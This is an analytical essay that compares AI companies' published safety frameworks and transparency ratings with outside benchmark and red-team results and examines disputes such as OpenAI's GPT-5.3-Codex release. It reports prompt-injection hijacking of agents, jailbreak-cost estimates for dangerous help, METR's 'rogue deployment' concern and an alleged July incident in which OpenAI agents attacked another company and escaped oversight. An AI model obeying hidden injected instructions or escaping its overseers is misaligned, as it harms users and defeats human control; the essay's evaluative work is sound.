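In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper scored twelve companies' safety frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers point out that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

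Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks and ignored system cards and research papers, partly so that companies that publish more wouldn't have an advantage. Their grades are therefore a purer measure of written commitments than the Safety Index, but a weaker measure of practice. They explain that a company with strong internal practices and a sparse framework could score lower than a weaker company that writes more clearly. A company could also score well with capability thresholds that are too high to be useful, because the criteria test whether a commitment is present rather than whether it is well designed.

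xAI shows the clearest difference between what a company promises and what it discloses. It scored 75% on the criterion for telling the public about risks, tying with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft for the highest score among the twelve companies. But it shares last place in the FMTI, which scores what companies have disclosed. Stelling and colleagues themselves note that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

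Google DeepMind, by contrast, scored 25% on the same criterion because its framework didn't commit the company to publishing system cards or other risk assessments, but Google ranks second among the eight developers in the FMTI comparison. Of these two companies, the one that promised more disclosure disclosed less in practice.

Ambitious promises may also be easier for some companies to make than for others. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers treat as the leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). The others may have good practices that the leaders could copy. But Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to carry out their commitments, which would make strong commitments easier to publish. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates,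 came third overall, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

### Counting evidence of kept commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring conduct. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments with the White House, including promises to protect model weights and to look for faults in their own models by attacking them. The study broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had acted. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which signed last, scored 13%, and the average was 53%.

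Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that the companies had disclosed themselves by the end of 2024. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis so that each company would control its own score. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven in full without publishing evidence of it, and still scored badly. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, but companies have a reason not to describe their security in detail.

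Later evidence suggests that some of these zeros went to companies that had taken safety measures but hadn't disclosed them. In the 2025 FMTI, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies had disclosed enough about protecting model weights from theft to earn the point, partly because the FMTI process led some of them to disclose more. IBM earned the point after scoring zero on weight security in the White House study. It might have introduced its protections between the two studies, or it might equally have had them all along.

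The study's rules could also make a company look better than its conduct warranted. Fourteen of the 16 companies earned full marks on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, many of them only because they made no audio or image models. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with child-safety organisations. The researchers believed that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but their rule was to credit constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them.

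### How far the ratings agree with each other

| Ratings compared | Developers in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FMTI and Safety Index | 8 | 0.79 |
| FMTI and framework grades | 6 | 0.54 |
| FMTI and White House scores | 6 | −0.26 |
| Safety Index and framework grades | 5 | 0.90 |
| Safety Index and White House scores | 4 | 0.80 |
| Framework grades and White House scores | 8 | 0.86 |

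The Safety Index, the framework grades and the White House scores agree closely with one another, and the FMTI agrees less well with two of them. The three safety ratings may all reflect real differences in how careful companies are. Or they may all give credit for writing about safety in particular, whereas the FMTI also gives credit for writing about data and energy. The correlations can't show which explanation is right, because all three safety ratings depend heavily on company documents.

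The ratings also share sources and people. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the scoring. The White House study based its method on the FMTI and shares two authors with it. Agreement between these ratings is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between ratings produced separately from different evidence.

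Across the six companies that both studies rate, FMTI and White House scores have a correlation of −0.26. It is negative mainly because of IBM, which ranks first on the FMTI but last of the six in the White House study, with 53%. Without IBM, the correlation is about 0.3. Five or six companies are too few to establish whether the two ratings are related.

Scores meant to measure the same thing can also differ widely. For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) built an automated system that searches for a model's public documentation and has three language models vote on whether each topic is covered in detail, mentioned or absent. They gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. xAI was among the leaders, at about 80%, alongside Anthropic and Microsoft.

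The FMTI gave xAI 14 out of 100 in the same month. The two scores cover different Grok models, and xAI may have documented the later one better. But Mamirov and colleagues also gave much less weight to the data and computing questions that many developers don't answer, and their system could give credit for a brief mention where the FMTI requires specific information. Whether xAI counts as transparent therefore depends heavily on who designs the score. A study that found a link between transparency and safety practice using one of these scores might not find it using the other.

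### The panel's view of stated commitments

The Future of Life Institute reports that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concludes that this makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

The evidence for this finding is narrower than its wording, since it comes mainly from the Information Sharing domain and concerns politics. Panellists contrasted the public statements of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's conduct towards policymakers, which one panellist called largely uncooperative. They noted that Elon Musk personally supported SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while his company xAI was silent on most policy questions. They also criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, a later Californian law that requires large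 developers to publish safety frameworks, and for shifting its position on legislation in Illinois.

A company can test its models thoroughly and still lobby against a safety law, which it might oppose because of the cost or because it prefers national rules to state ones. The contrast between leaders' speeches and their companies' lobbying is good evidence that the speeches don't reliably indicate how the companies will lobby. It is much weaker evidence about whether a system card accurately describes a company's tests, or whether a company with a detailed framework has better safeguards than one without.

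The panel's findings on whistleblowing are more relevant to practice because they compare companies' written policies with evidence of their conduct, which a correlation between two sets of document-based scores can't do. Panellists judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies for protecting staff who raise concerns. At Google DeepMind, for instance, they cited complaints of retaliation and employee dissent over military contracts. Some of these cases rest on allegations, and they concern the treatment of staff rather than the testing of models.

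## Documentation compared with how models behave in outside tests

When an outside researcher sends a model a harmful request and records the answer, the result doesn't depend on what the developer wrote about the model. Expert grades lack this independence because the experts work largely from company documents.

Test results are an imperfect guide to safety practice. They measure the models a developer produces, and a developer can train a model to do well on a public test without making it safer in other ways. But careful developers should, on average, make models that are harder to misuse. If documentation tracks practice, the developers that disclose the most should tend to do well in outside tests.

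### Four benchmarks and their results

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The Future of Life Institute collected results from four benchmarks in May 2026 for the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index.

HELM Safety, from Stanford, averages a model's scores on five tests, including tests of whether it resists jailbreaks, shows social bias and wrongly refuses harmless requests. AIR-Bench, whose results Stanford also publishes, contains 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories based on regulations and company policies, and measures how often a model appropriately refuses. TrustLLM combines more than 30 datasets on topics such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The dashboard of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, averages scores on six tests, including tests of whether a model answers hazardous virology questions, whether it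 lies under pressure, and whether attackers can hijack it when it works as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools).

| Developer and model | Information Sharing grade | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | B+ | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | B− | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | B− | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
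| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | D | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 Max | D | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | D | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | D− | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral, Mistral Large | D− | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Meta, the ninth company in the index, is missing because no results were available for its model. The Information Sharing grade is the expert panel's judgement of openness. Most of the developers have similar TrustLLM scores, with only 0.05 between first place and seventh.

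### How closely the results follow disclosure

The correlations below are original calculations from the published grades and scores. A positive number means that developers that disclose more also tend to do better in the test.

| Benchmark | Information Sharing, 8 developers | Information Sharing without Mistral | FMTI total, 7 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
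| AIR-Bench | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| TrustLLM | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| CAIS dashboard | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

All of these correlations are positive, but most are too weak to rule out chance. One time in twenty, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least about 0.74 with eight developers, or 0.79 with seven. Only the CAIS dashboard's correlation, 0.78, exceeds the threshold for its number of developers. With four benchmarks, at least one would exceed its threshold by chance up to 19% of the time.

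The link is also weaker than the one between Information Sharing and the panel's grades for Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks, as one would expect if the panel gave some credit for disclosure itself. But the benchmarks also cover a narrower range of conduct than the panel considered, which may explain some of the difference.

Much of the remaining agreement comes from Mistral, which is tied for the lowest Information Sharing grade and ranks last on all four benchmarks. Without Mistral, none of the correlations would be distinguishable from chance, and the one for AIR-Bench would be close to zero.

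The FMTI column also has a mismatch in dates, because Wan and colleagues scored the flagship models of 2025. An earlier set of AIR-Bench results, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) retrieved in November, is closer in time. These results have a correlation of 0.61 with the FMTI across the seven developers in both. For HELM Safety results that the institute retrieved on the same day, the correlation is 0.70 across six developers. The link looks stronger when the dates match more closely, but with so few developers neither correlation is statistically significant (the threshold is about 0.89 with six).

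### Two faults in the published scores

The correlations also depend on two odd figures for Google. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, the part of HELM Safety that tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions. The zero probably comes from a scoring fault, because random guessing would get about a third of the answers right and Google's previous model scored 0.96. Google's average of 0.87 leaves out BBQ, while the other developers' averages include it, even though Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14 is also worse than guessing.

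The correlation between HELM Safety and Information Sharing is weaker if all developers are treated alike. Counting Google's zero would lower its average to 0.70 and the correlation from 0.68 to 0.46. Dropping BBQ for every developer would lower the correlation to 0.40.

The error in Google's AIR-Bench score, by contrast, weakens the correlation with Information Sharing. Google's published average is 0.77, but its scores in the benchmark's four main categories range from 0.81 to 0.85, and an average can't be lower than every score that goes into it. Replacing 0.77 with the average of the four, about 0.83, would raise the correlation from 0.38 to 0.53.

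### How much agreement to expect

The benchmarks don't agree closely with one another. Correlations between pairs of them range from 0.47, for HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, to 0.77. A developer's Information Sharing grade, which has a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 with the benchmarks, is therefore about as useful for predicting its place on one of them as its place on another.

Developers' benchmark rankings can also change within months. Among the seven developers with AIR-Bench results in both November 2025 and May 2026, the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.51. Z.ai's score rose from 0.55 to 0.94 and DeepSeek's from 0.48 to 0.78, with a different model tested each time. Companies may have improved their safety training or trained their models to do well on this test. The Z.ai model tested in November was also a smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air. Whatever the reason, even a perfect measure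 of a company's general carefulness couldn't have predicted both rankings well.

The weak correlations are therefore as compatible with a weak link between documentation and practice as with a stronger one that noisy tests partly hide.

### Developers that break the pattern

Alibaba is the clearest case of a company that discloses little and does well in outside tests. It has a D for Information Sharing, yet its model has the highest HELM Safety score of the eight and ties with Anthropic's on AIR-Bench. Its documents alone gave little reason to expect either result. Alibaba's place on the CAIS dashboard is less certain, because it has no result for the agent-hijacking test, on which most of the other developers got their worst or second-worst score. If it had matched Z.ai's score on that test, its average would have worsened from 56.3 to 59.6, putting it behind Google.

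Z.ai's lead on AIR-Bench is harder to interpret, because a model could get a perfect score there by refusing everything. Z.ai's model scored only 0.46 on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that checks for needless refusals, while the other seven scored between 0.75 and 0.97. But excessive caution can't be the whole explanation, because the same model also had the lowest score of the eight, 0.81, on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests that an overcautious model should refuse. Until someone explains these results, Z.ai's AIR-Bench score is poor evidence that the company is careful.

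Google's profile is the opposite of Alibaba's. It shares second place for Information Sharing, but its model scored below Alibaba's on HELM Safety and below both Alibaba's and Z.ai's on AIR-Bench, even with the corrected average of 0.83. The model finished no higher than joint fourth on any of the four benchmarks. A customer who wanted a model that refuses harmful requests and chose Google over Alibaba for its fuller documentation would have got the weaker model by these measures.

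xAI's disclosure and its test results moved in opposite directions. In the Winter 2025 edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute reported a C for its Information Sharing, and by the summer the grade had fallen to a D. Over roughly the same period, its AIR-Bench score rose from 0.40, for Grok 4, to 0.77, for Grok 4.3. Two observations of one company can't establish a trend, but a reader who took the lower grade as a sign of worsening safeguards would have been wrong about this test.

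As expected, Anthropic and OpenAI rank high on both documentation and outside tests, and Mistral ranks low on both. Mistral's model scored 0.47 on HarmBench, the jailbreak test within HELM Safety, while Alibaba's and OpenAI's models both scored 0.99.

### What refusal tests leave out

HELM Safety and AIR-Bench mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and they are weak evidence about its safeguards against the most dangerous kinds of help. The CAIS dashboard's virology test uses expert-level questions whose answers could help someone cause harm, and a lower score means the model refused more often. Anthropic scored 42.3, xAI 43.9 and OpenAI 84.0, while the other five scored between 98.4 and 100. Alibaba's model, one of those five, had the best HELM Safety score of the eight but refused almost none of these questions. A high average for refusing ordinary harmful requests therefore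 doesn't mean a model will refuse these, though some developers may have decided to answer them because the same knowledge is useful in legitimate research.

A hijacked agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in, say, an email it was asked to read. The user's own request may be harmless, so the model has nothing to refuse. On the dashboard's agent test, OpenAI (41.5) and Anthropic (44.5) had the best (lowest) scores, Google came third with 68.0, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored above 90. Among the seven developers with a result, the correlation between performance on this test and Information Sharing is 0.92, far higher than for any of the four overall scores. This result was picked from more than a dozen separate tests, so it could easily be a fluke. It could also mean that more open developers put more work into safety measures that are harder than training a model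 to refuse.

Tests of public models cannot show whether anyone at the company has the power to stop a release, whether employees can safely raise concerns, or what risks exist inside the company. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Perfect AIR-Bench scores for all four companies would not have changed that conclusion.

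Open weights make benchmark scores even less informative. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral let anyone download their leading models, and the Future of Life Institute found that none of the three had safeguards designed to survive tampering. Z.ai's score of 0.94 on AIR-Bench applies to the model as Z.ai released it. People who download the model can remove its safeguards, and Z.ai can't repair copies already on other people's computers.

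Open weights also make it harder to treat transparency scores as a sign of safety. Wan and colleagues found that open-model developers tend to score higher on the FMTI than closed-model developers, although DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. Where openness about a model goes together with releasing its weights, a developer may be more transparent and have weaker safeguards for the same reason.

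### Tests by governments and independent groups

Several organisations have tested models under deliberate attack, which is closer to real misuse than a fixed list of questions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the public competition that best matches the 2025 FMTI. The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attempt generally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

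At least one attack succeeded against every model, but the success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Claude and GPT models were the hardest to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models, and 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

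Anthropic's first place among the eight developers on the FMTI fits these results, but Google's second place and xAI's last place don't. xAI's Grok 4 was among the more robust models in the reruns, close to OpenAI's. The high vulnerability of Alibaba's Qwen3 VL is a reason not to read too much into the HELM Safety score of the company's later model.

Competition participants could choose which models to attack, but the organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced a similar number of attackers. The set-up still differed between models in a few ways. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of only three models that reasoned before answering, and nobody knows how much that affected its result. The paper's authors also include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but none from Google. Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, did much better in the reruns, at 16%.

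A newer comparison covers safeguards against the most dangerous misuse. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the US research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated the cost of finding one that reliably produced help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no such attack on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, the cost was under $300.

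Google and OpenAI both have a B− for disclosure, so a reader could not have predicted the difference in their results from that grade. xAI's D, however, fits its weak result. FAR.AI treats its findings as a minimum because it tested a selection of known attacks, and a skilled attacker might find others.

Models from developers with similar transparency scores can behave very differently. DeepSeek's FMTI score was only three points below OpenAI's, but its models did much worse in security tests published in September 2025 by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on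 the US models to follow an attacker's instructions.

CAISI's comparison warrants caution because CAISI chose both the tests and the models, and its announcement quotes the US Secretary of Commerce praising the comparison as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". But the hijacking competition's results were similar. Participants succeeded at least once in every scenario they tried against DeepSeek's V3.1, but in only 13 of 37 against Opus 4.5. The two sources aren't fully independent, because CAISI contributed to the analysis of the competition, though the attacks came from members of the public.

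Other government evaluations are less useful for comparing safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The British and American institutes had switched off the closed US models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, so the results don't show whose safeguards were better. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking focused on capability and censorship.

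In the named comparisons, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were harder to misuse than most, and DeepSeek did poorly wherever it was included. Results for xAI were mixed. Grok 4 resisted hijacking fairly well in the competition, but Grok 4.5 was the easiest to break of the four models FAR.AI tested. Google did badly in both tests. Fuller disclosure thus goes with stronger safeguards for Anthropic and OpenAI, but readers who inferred strong safeguards from Google's disclosure would have been wrong.

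The broadest government evidence comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on two years of testing by the UK AI Security Institute of more than 30 systems. The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort required varied widely. Experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system's protections against biological misuse, and over seven hours to break those of another released six months later. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money companies put into building, testing and deploying their defences, and to which systems they chose to protect most strongly.

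That finding supports using attack tests as evidence of practice, since a model's resistance seems to depend on work the developer chose to do. The institute has also worked directly with leading companies on their safeguards, so it knows more about that work than the benchmark designers do. But it doesn't name the developers in its comparisons, so outsiders can't check whether the companies with the strongest defences also published the fullest reports.

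## Checks of whether reports' claims and promises hold up

Reviewers can compare a report's conclusions with the results printed beside them, and a developer's promises with its later conduct. Outside tests show how a model behaves, but not whether its developer described it accurately. Each check concerns a single claim or promise, so it doesn't require a large sample of companies or an overall grade for carefulness. But reviewers tend to check doubtful claims, so a list of failures can't show how often reports are wrong.

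### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviews the dangerous-capability tests that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published for their recent models. It concludes that the companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. Stein-Perlman also set up the website AISafetyClaims.org to analyse companies' claims about such tests.

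OpenAI claimed that its o3 model had not crossed its High risk threshold for biological capabilities. It wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross that threshold. The published evidence was four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation, meaning it was too easy to measure further progress. Stein-Perlman argued that these results seemed to suggest that o3 had the dangerous capability, and certainly didn't rule it out. OpenAI didn't explain how it had reached the opposite conclusion or what result would have changed that conclusion.

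OpenAI may still have been right, since a model could answer experts' questions well but be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. But OpenAI didn't make that argument, so readers had to work it out themselves and guess how much weight the company gave it.

The other two developers' biology claims had similar gaps. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities, but it shared only the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic stated that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern, but mostly didn't explain what its thresholds meant or which tests it had based that conclusion on. Anthropic had warned for an earlier model that one biology test was saturated and could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, but it didn't repeat the warning when it reported on the Claude 4 models.

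The results on hacking were more mixed. OpenAI claimed that its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been sufficient. Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to suggest that its models lacked dangerous hacking capabilities, though it also didn't say what score would have changed its view.

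None of the three companies appears to have published a reply, but their claims about biology soon changed. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that by August 2025, all three and xAI said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, but argued that safeguards made the models safe to release. The earlier claims may still have been true, because the newer models were more capable. The new claims are harder to check. A developer can support a claim about capability by publishing test scores, but a claim about safeguards also depends on whether the classifiers are running and how well the company protects the model's weights from theft.

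OpenAI's later *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) addresses part of Stein-Perlman's complaint. It names three hacking tests, explains that a model must do well on all of them before OpenAI considers rating it High for cybersecurity, and describes what each test fails to measure. Readers can therefore follow the reasoning from the scores to the rating much better than they could for o3.

### How the testing method changes the score

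A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting its best performance. A model may do badly because it lacks a tool, stops too early or formats its answer wrongly, and users can often fix such problems. Stein-Perlman gives three examples of how much elicitation can matter.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks from RE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | Anthropic obtained the lower score and METR the higher one |
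| Google DeepMind's AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | The lower score allows one attempt per task and the higher one several |
| One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers repeated Meta's tests with better elicitation |

Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on the same RE-Bench tasks in the company's own tests, while METR had got more than twice that score from an older model. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why.

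The number of attempts allowed can determine whether a test records success or failure. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer that allows one attempt would usually record a failure, while one that allows ten would usually record a success. Both reports would be accurate, and which is more informative depends on the task. Extra attempts help a user who can tell which one worked, as is often possible with code, but they help much less when checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory.

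A badly supported claim can still be true. Meta concluded that its model lacked dangerous hacking capabilities, and Stein-Perlman accepts that this was true even though Meta's tests were poor. A reader who relied on Meta's conclusion would have been right by luck, and the same method might have missed a dangerous capability in a stronger model.

Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked and points out that nobody can analyse elicitation systematically from public information. The examples show that some published scores greatly understate what a model can do, but not how many do.

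### Whether outsiders could repeat the tests

Readers could check the scores developers report if the reports described the tests in enough detail to repeat them. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers 13 companies, Wan and colleagues found that four had tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and that one had made its risk tests reproducible. Some of the other companies may have tested thoroughly without publishing enough to get credit in the index.

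No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions may score well because it has memorized the answers. This would exaggerate its capabilities on a knowledge test and could make it look safer than it is on a refusal test.

Evidence is also thin for many smaller models. *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from Stanford's HELM project. Mahule, who wrote the paper, judged 38% of the claims to be well supported and 20% to be unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the least support, with 26% well supported and 28% unsubstantiated. The grades measure how much evidence came with each claim, so an unsubstantiated claim may still be true.

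A larger study suggests that the safety wording in a model card depends mainly on the model's developer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, analysed the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, and 75% had fields specifically for safety. Cards from the same developer tended to be similar. Meta's and Google's cards used many safety-related terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of these terms in its card.

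The safety sections that Chae and colleagues read often contained general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", which a developer can paste into every card without testing anything. Many of the sections didn't name a test, describe the failures testers had seen, or explain what kinds of attack made the model less safe.

Counting keywords is a crude way to measure documentation, and it doesn't measure practice. Alibaba's cards are sparse, yet one of its later models got the highest HELM Safety score among eight developers. Alibaba has also published a usage policy for Qwen that the cards don't mention. Still, if the wording mostly follows a developer's house style, a reader can't learn much from it about how carefully the developer tested a particular model.

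### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Checking a promise is hard because people may disagree about what the developer promised. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Days later the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the company's safety framework required.

The dispute is about a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that lists what the company must do when a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity. One item requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning protections in case a model used by many employees deceives them or sabotages their work. The item contains no other condition, but the next column, which describes the risk, refers to models that could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction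 with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. In Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, an OpenAI spokesperson added that the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

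The framework's text favours the Midas Project's reading. A separate table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. If the cybersecurity requirement also applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would add very little. The framework's description of the risk gives OpenAI's reading some support, and at least one outsider was unsure about the requirement long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a commentary on the new version, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating but added the word "probably".

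The two sides disagree less about what OpenAI did. For five months, the company had been monitoring employees' use of its coding models, but it reviewed that use only after it happened. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm the way adequate internal safeguards would need to.

Even on OpenAI's reading, its case depended on the model's long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts. The evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested improved long-horizon autonomy. CAISI saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours. But the model failed the hardest of OpenAI's attack scenarios that involved evading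 defences, and it solved none of the multi-stage challenges in a separate test by the security company Irregular.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High cybersecurity capability, but applied that rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule the capability out. For long-range autonomy, however, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have been required under either reading of the framework.

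The complaint mattered legally because SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, had come into force in January. The law lets large developers choose their own rules but requires them to follow those rules, and it forbids misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling on the complaint has been published.

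The argument over autonomy resurfaced after OpenAI's models attacked another company during an internal test in July. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. According to Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, OpenAI didn't directly answer whether the models had reached Critical, its highest risk level, but promised to publish a technical report after a review. By August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

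California later sued OpenAI over the July attack. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. Even a judgment might not settle what the Preparedness Framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex, because the state sued under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws.

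Outsiders learned about the gap in the safeguards largely because OpenAI described it. A company that disclosed less could attract fewer complaints even if it broke more promises.

### Missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next complaint was easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. The company promised to assess each new model in four areas (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign it a tier from one to three in each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that none of the system cards for OpenAI's next three major releases contained these tiers. Those were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

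OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied with the law. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its work on serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation. OpenAI did publish assessments under the older framework. But that framework has no category for loss of control, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

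Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the system cards without having to interpret ambiguous wording. Their absence doesn't show that OpenAI skipped the assessments, because its staff could have assigned tiers and kept them private. The Astra card also includes relevant findings, such as that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor. However, a reader who used the framework to predict what OpenAI would publish would have been wrong three times in a row.

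### Written policies and the treatment of staff

The AI Safety Index panel criticized the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on protecting whistleblowers, which suggests that even detailed policies can fail. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Meta bring its culture into line with its policy.

An absence of reported incidents is harder to interpret. The institute found none at Z.ai, but it also found no clear channel for employees to report them. Without such a channel, complaints may go unrecorded, and complaints at large American companies are more likely to reach journalists. The panel's finding is therefore good evidence that a written policy doesn't guarantee good treatment, but it doesn't show that companies with better policies treat whistleblowers worse.

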